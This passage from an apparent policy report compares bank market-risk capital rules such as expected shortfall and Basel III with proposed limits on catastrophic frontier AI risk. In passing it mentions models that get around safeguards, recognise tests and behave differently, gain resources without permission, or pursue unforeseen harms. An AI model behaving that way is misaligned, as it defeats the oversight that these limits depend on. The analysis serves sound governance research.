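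The opposite reading is that the reform worked through the regulator's formula. When the Committee proposed a 97.5% ES in October 2013, it also used that measure to calibrate the revised standardised approach. On this view, banks that gave up their models still moved to a requirement that reflects ES, but they could no longer choose the data, the correlations or the shape of the tail. The formula leaves much less room for the threefold differences the Committee found between banks' models in 2013, or for the under-reporting Begley and colleagues found at banks short of capital. The banks in the ISDA study welcomed the new formula as an improvement on the old one, and many considered it simpler, more transparent and more stable than the models.

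This reading is right about consistency but weaker on tail risk. The link between the formula and ES has loosened since 2013. The Committee's cuts to the risk weights in 2019 were partly meant to reach a target total, and the EU has now taken another 10% off the result. More fundamentally, the formula applies market moves of a fixed size and never calculates the average loss in the tail of a bank's own portfolio. If the prescribed fall in a share price is 40%, an option the bank has sold that pays out only after a fall of more than 50% may add much less to the requirement than it could eventually cost. Using ES to help choose the size of the move does not change that, so banks have an incentive to take risks just beyond the prescribed move, similar to the incentive they had under VaR.

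Regulators do not seem to regard the retreat as a success. The Committee relaxed the model tests in 2019, and the European and American changes of 2026 should make models more attractive. Risk managers told Risk.net that the US changes made models viable for American banks (*FRTB models find salvation in US Basel III proposal*). If banks return to ES, the rules will limit how much it can add to their capital requirements, permanently in some American cases and until 2030 in Europe.

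## Frontier AI risk limits and the proposals drawn from banking

Bank regulators spent a decade arguing over which statistic of a bank's losses should determine how much capital it must hold. Most limits on frontier AI depend on what a model can do, such as whether it can guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon, rather than on losses. The developer usually sets the limit and decides whether the model has reached it.

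### Limits in law and company policy

The main EU text on frontier AI risk limits is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In its fourth commitment, signatories promise to specify which of these risks they would accept and to decide on that basis whether to develop, sell or use a model.

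CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must set measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on the model's capabilities. They may release the model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, but they choose that level themselves. Setting the level in advance stops a company from relaxing it just before a release, though the company can still choose a lax level at the start.

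Signatories must also estimate each risk, though not necessarily in numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the Code accepts a label such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Developers must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss some of its capabilities, or users get around the safeguards. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

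American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a severity but no maximum probability, and developers set their own capability thresholds in a framework they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under both laws the state receives summaries of the risks instead of the underlying test data, and cannot independently verify them. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) is the first state law to require annual independent audits,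 starting in 2028.

| Rule or policy | Form of the limit | Who estimates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers, with risk estimates in words or numbers | The developer, with outside assessors in some cases |
| California SB 53 | A severity in the law, capability thresholds in the developer's framework | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own framework | The developer |
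| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own framework | The developer, with independent audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, with risk reports since February 2026 | The company |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | The company |
| Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds, with a written safety argument for some risks | The company |
| Meta | Capability thresholds that can stop a release | The company |

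The companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. Under Meta's framework, crossing one can mean that the company does not release the model or stops developing it. Under OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy, each higher threshold requires stricter safeguards. *Open Problems* finds that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU Code requires. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause in some circumstances, but, as Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), the February 2026 version replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a published framework for only five of the eight developers it compares.

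Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, public agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. The limit for the worse outcome is a hundred times stricter, so the two limits form a crude curve of severity against probability. None of the AI rules in the table sets a probability limit of this kind.

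The rules are also less clear about models that a company uses only in-house. California and New York cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. In the EU, developers must write a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market, but for an internal model the main document is a general safety framework. Developers also decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's code and computers, so a rule that applies mainly at release can miss some of the riskiest uses.

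### From capabilities to risk

Koessler and colleagues compare three bases for a limit. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure but a very poor guide to risk, so they would use it only to flag models for closer review. A model's capabilities are a better guide, and a direct estimate of risk would be best if it were reliable.

They recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then work out which capabilities would take it past that point, and use those capabilities as the working limit. The Basel Committee similarly used ES to calibrate the standardised approach. Working out which capabilities exceed the accepted risk requires a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to a harm.

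Suppose a company will accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and it believes ten groups a year will attempt one. Its model can then raise each group's chance of success by up to about one in 100,000. The company still has to judge which test results would indicate an increase of that size. If a hundred groups actually make an attempt each year, its capability threshold allows ten times the risk it meant to accept.

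Researchers have started to fill in these steps for cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Murray showed security experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that an attacker with that model would complete one step of an attack. *Open Problems* reports that a related method has produced nine risk models of cyberattacks. There is no historical data to start from when modeling loss of control over an AI system.

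Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set a risk limit despite these problems. A limit puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, so a company can compare what it spends on preventing each. It also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate first and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. But a limit also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to split the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, five assessors might each judge the chance of one step, such as acquiring the pathogen or growing enough of it. No assessor then knows which answer would get the model approved. But errors in the same direction compound, so five estimates that are each a fifth too low give a product that is 67% too low.

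Other industries offer no obvious number to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The right number also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer's systems posed ten separate dangers, each just within a limit of one in 10,000, the total risk could be nearly one in 1,000. *Open Problems* finds that companies mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and seldom explain how to add them up.

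Many developers measure how much risk a new model adds, but some use their own previous model as the baseline and others use a competitor's. If each release may add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk from the one before, ten releases can add a full point without breaching the limit.

### Safety buffers modelled on Basel III

In 2025 and 2026, several writers drew on banking and finance to propose firmer safeguards: safety buffers, a mix of estimates and fixed requirements, capital reserves, and catastrophe bonds. None of these proposals would cap ES for AI. Touzet and colleagues come closest, explaining both VaR and ES and calling ES a much better measure of extreme risk.

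Mehta borrows the most from bank regulation. Company policies deal with one model at a time, which Mehta sees as a gap because AI developers might build up similar risks together, as many banks had by 2007. For instance, a trick that gets past the safeguards of one company's AI agent might work on its competitors' agents before any of them can respond. Mehta's system covers the models that developers use internally, where current rules are weakest. One part sends reports of dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse and on to specialist teams. The other adapts six features of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the financial crisis.

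| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier systems |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for systemically important AI developers |
| Buffers that grow in a credit boom | Requirements that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published data on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
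| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model |
| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts |

The buffer in the first row consists of work and restrictions, not money. Three metrics determine its size. The first, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), represents how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

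$$\mathrm{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent that about 400 employees use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has revealed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the regulator takes the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This roughly doubles the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta blames the partial disclosure for that result, but fuller disclosure about tools would not be enough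 to change it. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold, so the developer would also have to narrow the range for reach.

The second metric is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour gets more weight if the tester is independent and has deeper access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
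|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

Only 588 of the 1,680 hours count toward the 1,000-hour minimum for the strictest tier. The developer could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own staff, so the weights slow this route to the minimum but don't rule it out. Mehta suggests also discounting hours that repeat earlier tests.

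The third metric measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. Because it does badly on all three metrics, it loses most of its outgoing network access and can't write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer may not give it new users or tools, and must pay for an independent evaluation. All the thresholds and weights are illustrative, and Mehta wants a pilot to calibrate them.

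Mehta expects developers to game the metrics and draws the defences from banking. Any trained assessor could use published tables to score autonomy and reach, and these tables would serve the same purpose as the output floor. (The floor is a minimum, though Mehta describes it as a cap.) Developers would publish their own ECAR next to the standardised one, outside auditors could check both, and misreporting would carry penalties. Highly capable models would have a minimum value for reach, so isolating one would not reduce its ECAR to zero. The buffers would mostly follow trends over weeks or months, so developers would gain less from timing a release, but a dangerous test result could tighten the buffers at once.

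The best argument for this system is that it automatically penalizes a developer for secrecy and skipped tests. Under most current policies, a developer that tests less also finds fewer reasons to hold back.

But the defences do not fix a weakness in the formula, which measures autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If every developer doubles the reach of its systems, *R* and ECAR stay the same for all of them, although a misaligned model could do more damage than before. For a system that already leads the industry in both respects, only more computing power can raise ECAR. The shifting baseline is a problem here too, in a system that should detect risks building up across the industry. Mehta would also watch benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities, which would catch some of what ECAR misses.

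Despite its name, compute-at-risk has little in common with value-at-risk, because it has no confidence level and contains no probability. It does vary with the size of a possible disaster, but calculating expected shortfall from it would also require estimating how likely each outcome is. Mehta cites the 2016 trading-book reform as a response to banks gaming their models, but does not discuss its move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall.

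### Requirements that do not depend on a probability

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. For example, an airliner must be able to keep climbing if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and a nuclear plant must withstand a major break in a coolant pipe even if its most important safety system fails at the same time.

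Such requirements cover only the accidents that somebody thought of. In 1975 an American study of reactor safety was the first to estimate the probabilities of many different chains of failure. Four years later, a series of equipment faults and human errors at Three Mile Island led to an accident of a kind that the fixed analysis had struggled to predict. The nuclear industry then began to use probabilities much more widely, but it kept the fixed requirements too. Banks likewise use VaR and ES alongside stress tests, in which the regulator chooses a severe recession or market crash and the bank works out whether it would survive.

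The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies least on probability. It is meant to keep a submarine's hull watertight and ensure that the crew can recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that can be verified by observation, measurement or testing, such as the pressure a hull withstood or where a piece of steel came from and how it was tested. The programme does not accept a probability of failure as evidence, because nobody can verify one. Without the required evidence, the submarine is not certified, however good the work was. Separate groups oversee the design, the materials, and the construction and testing, so that each can check the others.

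Even here, engineers use probabilities for new technology that has no track record. Touzet and colleagues cite a study that estimated the likelihood of lithium-ion battery fires on submarines to improve the design. Certification still depends on verified evidence.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of rule. In one framework they describe, developers would estimate how much harm their systems might do and how likely it is, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. For the worst outcomes, they argue that the probability must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. They accept that nobody can do this today. Engineers can't list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, models sometimes get around their rules, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety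 people can verify mathematically.

The demand for zero risk goes further than the examples do. An airliner that can climb on one engine can still crash for other reasons, and SUBSAFE aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. The five industries do show that a regulator can require proof that a system survives a particular failure without first agreeing on how likely that failure is.

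### Capital reserves and catastrophe bonds

The remaining proposals would use money to change what developers do. In 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed that developers hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. After 2008, regulators gave banks' risk managers more power over traders. The former trader thinks AI companies' safety researchers lack similar independence, partly because the companies pay them in shares. A capital requirement would make a risky model expensive before anything went wrong, whereas a lawsuit comes only afterwards. Investors would notice the cost and value the company less, so its managers would have a reason to make the model safer.

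The proposal gives illustrative rates as a share of what a developer earns from selling its model's output:

| Type of model | Reserve |
|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80% of its outputs formally verified | 1–3% of revenue |
| General-purpose, with good results in outside tests | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

A developer that earned $10 billion from a model of the last type would need a reserve of at least $2 billion to $3.5 billion. These rates give developers a clear reason to make their models easier to check. But the required reserve rises with sales instead of with the harm a model could do, so a dangerous model that the company kept for its own use would earn nothing and need no reserve. The trader agrees that deaths and social harm matter more than financial losses, but defends the proposal by arguing that cost is the tool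 policymakers actually have.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising the money from investors. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high return each year. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. A regulator could make such cover a condition of a developer's licence.

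The annual payment would be the expected loss plus a multiple of it as a reward for bearing the risk. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, because the risk is new and hard to model:

$$2\% + (4 \text{ to } 6)\times 2\% = 10\% \text{ to } 14\%$$

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is at most half of the $1 billion in damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under California's law, though according to the article the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

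The article proposes adding a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, to reward caution. It is less definite about what should trigger a payout. A court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission, would be quick to establish, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying out once the whole industry's losses pass a set level would avoid arguments over blame, but it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers.

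Of the proposals, the bond sounds closest to ES because its price depends on an expected loss, but investors can't lose more than they put in. Suppose one AI system has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage and another has the same chance of causing $500 billion. The expected loss on a $500 million bond is 2% of its value in both cases. Unless the safety index makes up for it, the price doesn't reflect how far damage exceeds the value of the bond, just as VaR doesn't reflect how far losses exceed its quantile.

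The article adds that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that a catastrophe is more likely than developers or regulators assume. But investors who already own AI shares might refuse the bonds even if they thought the risk was small, because an AI disaster would probably bring down the price of those shares just as the bonds lost their value. Hurricanes, by contrast, have little effect on the stock market.

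## Which lessons carry over to AI catastrophe limits

### Severity

Suppose an AI developer has two plans for a new system. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster and otherwise does no harm. The disaster would kill 2,000 people under the first plan and a billion under the second. A regulator that tolerates a 0.1% yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths would approve both plans.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
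|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a disaster | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 1 million |
| 97.5% ES | 80 | 40 million |

VaR is zero for both plans because each has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody, but ES separates them.

For harms this rare, however, ES is only a multiple of the expected loss. If the chance of any harm is at most 1 − α, VaR is zero at every level up to α. Extending the integral in the definition of ES down to zero then adds nothing, and the average of all the quantiles is the mean:

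$$\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{0}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du = \frac{E[L]}{1-\alpha}$$

At the 97.5% level, expected shortfall (ES) is 40 times the expected loss whenever the chance of harm is below 2.5%. Capping ES at 80 deaths a year is then the same as capping expected deaths at two a year, and a regulator could more simply state the limit that way. Raising the confidence level does not help much. At 99.99%, the ES of Plan 2 is a billion deaths, and it would still be a billion if the chance of disaster rose from 0.1% to 10%.

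Any error in the estimated probability of disaster carries through to an expected-loss limit. If the estimate is 0.1% but the true chance is 1%, the true expected shortfall is ten times the estimate. Disagreement among experts matters just as much. Suppose nine experts put the chance at one in a million and a tenth expert puts it at 1%. The average is about 0.1%, a thousand times the median, so the tenth expert alone may decide whether the plan passes.

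A probability limit depends on the same doubtful probability as an expected-loss limit, but applying it requires knowing only whether the harm would cross a line. An expected-loss limit also requires an estimate of how severe the harm would be, and multiplying two uncertain numbers makes the result less certain still. But leaving out severity is also an error, because it treats the two plans as equally harmful when one is 500,000 times worse, and few estimates of severity would be that far off.

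A harder problem is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dominate the expected number of deaths. Under a cap of two expected deaths, Plan 2 would pass only if its chance of disaster were at most one in 500 million. A one-in-a-billion chance that a system will kill all 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Nobody can refute a claim that such a small chance exists, so a regulator that accepted every such claim would approve nothing.

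A set of paired limits, like the curves that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries, works better. For example, a regulator could set only two limits, allowing a one in 1,000 chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a one in a million chance of more than a million deaths. Plan 1 passes and Plan 2 fails, and nobody has to defend a figure of one in 500 million. Above a million deaths, though, the rule again ignores how many people die. The regulator could add pairs for higher death tolls, but each would need a smaller probability, which is harder to estimate.

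### Calibration without a catastrophe

The Basel Committee could calibrate expected shortfall to an old rule and a recent crisis, but regulators setting limits on AI catastrophe risk have no earlier limit to match and no past AI catastrophe to use as a stress period.

One substitute is to borrow data from something similar. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* gives the example of a warehouse that replaces ordinary machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts from the record of the old machines and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size follows a heavy-tailed distribution called the generalized Pareto. If σ is the scale of that distribution and ξ its shape, the extreme failures add the following to the expected loss:

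$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi} \qquad (\xi < 1)$$

Experts choose ε and ξ at first, and the analyst corrects them as incidents accumulate. Until then, the result depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the result by five, and at 1 the expected loss is infinite. A warehouse would soon have enough incidents to correct a bad guess, but a bad guess about catastrophes would be corrected only after one had happened, which would be too late.

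Historical precedents are looser comparisons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps that could lead to each of six kinds of catastrophe, describes a historical precedent for each, and discusses how the precedent differs from the AI case. This helps an analyst see how a harm might spread, but a single precedent is little help in estimating how often to expect such a harm.

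*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way of imagining the missing catastrophes. One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the results to a running estimate of total risk, publishes the updated estimate and commissions the next scenario.

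Terrorism insurance provides a precedent, because a US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario places a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and specifies the amount of explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it.

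But the insurance exercise asks mainly for the size of the loss. An insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers near that corner in Atlanta, so it has something to base an answer on. It has no comparable records for the yearly probability of an attack without precedent, and the proposal needs both numbers. Its estimate of the yearly loss from sudden catastrophes is

$$\sum_k \hat{\lambda}_k\,\hat{\xi}_k$$

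where λ̂ₖ is the estimated yearly rate of scenario *k* and ξ̂ₖ is the estimated average loss if it happens. This is an expected loss, so it is also what an ES limit would require. A list of three invented scenarios shows how such a sum behaves:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Chemical attack | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
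| Engineered pandemic | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

The total is 10,007 expected deaths, or a 97.5% ES of about 400,000, and nearly all of it comes from the pandemic. The pandemic's probability affects the total most, and it is the figure the underwriters have the least evidence for. If they had put it at one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the total would have fallen by 90%.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that estimates of an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, so they make the total noisier without biasing it. If all the underwriters shared a bias, the process would not reveal it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns more generally that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

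The case for the method is that relying on observed events is worse, because it leaves out most imaginable catastrophes and so in effect gives them a probability of zero. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters also guards against overestimating the probability of a catastrophe, because underwriters who did not write a frightening story can still judge it very unlikely.

Measured risk also depends on which scenarios are included. Scenario writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble the past. Because each added scenario raises the total, a developer that wrote its own list could lower its measured risk by stopping early. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might prefer harms that people have not thought of, so some scenarios should stay secret, though secrecy would make outside checking harder. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible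 rule just because an exercise has produced a story about the end of the world.

Constructed scenarios could serve much as stress tests do in banking. A regulator can put the same scenario to every developer and ask how far the harm would spread and which safeguards would stop it. If the underwriters' probabilities are all ten times too low, ranking the developers by risk still gives the right order. But checking whether a developer meets a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires accurate absolute probabilities, which this method can't provide.

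### Testing for rare events

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000. If the true chance is *p* and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a chance of one in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 5% when *p* is exactly one in 10,000:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

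Verifying the limit would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, with the same system in comparable use throughout. Ten years without one would rule out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 26%. Plan 2's stricter limit of one in 500 million would take 1.5 billion years to verify.

Running many copies of a system at once does not shorten the time needed to check it against a catastrophe limit. A million copies that run for a year without a catastrophe show that the annual rate per copy is below about three in a million, but that still allows up to about three catastrophes a year across all the copies. The copies also share the same flaws, so their failures would not be independent.

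Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement excludes software faults. Showing that an aircraft meets it by operation alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers can demonstrate higher dependability by combining tests with models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think the improvement was large enough.

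Banks can test their limits much more easily, because the Basel backtest counts losses that should occur two or three times a year if the bank's model is accurate. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there is one serious attack a year, and it succeeds only if three safeguards all fail. If each fails less than once in 22 attempts and the failures are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is below one in 10,000. About 65 trials without a failure would support that failure rate for one safeguard with 95% confidence, so testing all three would take about 195 trials. Testing the yearly chance directly would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

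The result depends heavily on the three safeguards being independent. If a single trick defeats all three and attackers find it in one attack out of 1,000, the risk is at least ten times the tolerance. There is only about an 18% chance that the trick would appear in the 195 trials. Banks made a similar mistake before 2007 when they relied on correlations from calm years.

Testers can also use ordinary failures to estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build on a classic method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. The basic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 10,000 test sessions produce 30 kinds of failure that each occur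 exactly once, the next session has about a 0.3% chance of producing a new kind.

Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen level. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their bound was tighter than those from simpler versions of the classic method.

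The guarantee requires test tasks that resemble those the system will face in use, or a known way to correct for the difference. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. The bound counts every new kind of failure equally, whether it deletes a file or helps to start an epidemic, so, like VaR, it doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. Establishing a bound of one in 10,000 per session takes at least 30,000 test sessions, even if none of them fails. With that bound, a system that handled a million sessions a day could still produce about a hundred failures of unseen kinds on its first day.

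*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from test queries. It estimates the chance that each query produces a particular harmful behaviour, measures how the highest chance grows with the number of queries, and extends that trend to far more queries than anyone could test. This works if the test queries resemble later ones and the trend continues into the tail. The paper suggests updating the forecast after release, when real queries can show whether those assumptions hold. The forecast covers only the model's behaviour, so a regulator would still have to estimate how often that behaviour leads to deaths.

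Counts of near misses have a similar gap. Suppose developers report 20 cases a year in which attackers get past a model's safeguards. If one case in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 2%, and if one in a million would, the risk is 0.002%. We can't tell which rate is right from the number of reports, however large it is. But if the count doubles in a year and reporting has not changed, the risk has probably risen. *Open Problems* notes that the public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and incompatible with one another, so even the trend is currently hard to see.

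These records also go out of date quickly, because each new model weakens the case for counting its predecessor's years without an incident. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, find that established methods are still a usable foundation. These include field monitoring and accelerated testing, in which engineers apply unusual stress so that failures appear sooner. But they add that AI urgently needs new measurements because the systems change so fast.

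### Who makes the estimate

Banks' own models tended to underestimate risk when a lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, as Behn and colleagues found for German loans. Under the system that Touzet and colleagues describe for AI, public authorities would decide how much risk is tolerable, but the risk would still be estimated by the developer, which benefits from a low estimate.

A regulator could instead fix the main assumptions, such as the number of likely attackers and their chance of success without AI, and let developers supply only test results. It could also use the estimate from this standard method to set a floor under the developer's own estimate, but it would need to choose the level of the floor carefully. Suppose the tolerance is one in 10,000, a developer estimates the risk at one in 50,000, and the standard method gives one in 8,000. A floor at 72.5% of the standard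 estimate, as in banking, would be about one in 11,000, so the system would pass. In banking, the discount lets a bank hold somewhat less capital, but here it would allow a system that the full standard estimate would rule out. Using the higher of the two full estimates is safer when the regulator is deciding whether to permit a system.

One objection to a crude standard method is that developers know their systems better than any regulator does. The method would block some safe systems and approve some dangerous ones, and developers would learn to design around it, just as banks can take risks slightly beyond the market moves in a prescribed formula. Its fixed assumptions would also need revision whenever attackers change their methods. But these flaws are easier to see than a bias hidden in a developer's model, because a regulator can publish its assumptions and let outsiders challenge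 them.

Outside assessors are a partial remedy. *Open Problems* reports that in many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication. Proposed fixes include pooled funding, rotation of assessors from a list the regulator keeps, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Mehta raises the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reports to watch or coerce companies, and suggests legal limits on the use of the data and clauses that end the system unless legislators renew it.

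Limited liability gives AI developers a stronger reason to take tail risk than it gives banks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) makes the same point about a terrorist who uses AI to build a biological weapon, since the harm falls on society, not the developer.

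The prospect of extinction gives an AI developer's owners and staff a reason for caution that bank shareholders never had, since they would die along with everyone else. But each of them would bear only a tiny share of the total harm and may collect a large share of the profit. The prospect deters them even less if they believe a rival would build the same system anyway.

AI also adds a problem that banks did not have, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

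A flawed limit may still be better than none. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the computing power available for high-stakes training and let developers trade permits. A developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same computation. Christoph accepts that computing power is only a stand-in for harm and that companies might split their training runs to stay under a threshold. But bank capital rules involve the same trade-offs, and Christoph concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing".

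The argument is stronger for prices than for permissions. A price that is somewhat too low still gives a developer a reason to improve, but a government or a customer may drop other precautions because of a wrong approval. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping fixed requirements, such as limits on what a system may access, even for developers whose estimates pass.

### Competition between developers and states

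The American delay gave Europe and Britain a reason to put off the trading-book rules. AI developers and the states that host them face a similar temptation to delay. Mehta expects uneven rules to create regulatory havens. If strict requirements begin at a certain level of capability, companies may also race to reach it first or conceal how close they are.

Some states may still go ahead, as Canada and Japan did in banking, and partial adoption can greatly reduce risk. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, for a combined risk of 4.9%. If four meet a limit of 0.01% each and the fifth refuses, the combined risk falls to 1.04%. The fifth may then win customers and take more risks, but its own risk would have to rise almost fivefold before the combined risk exceeded the original 4.9%.

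The total is still about twenty times the 0.05% that all five would produce under the limit, and the countries that accepted it are exposed to the holdout's risk too. Banking crises also cross borders, but a government that leaves its own banks undercapitalised usually pays for much of the damage itself. The harm from a pandemic or a loss of control over AI is less likely to stay within the country whose rules were lax, so states have a weaker reason to tighten their rules alone.

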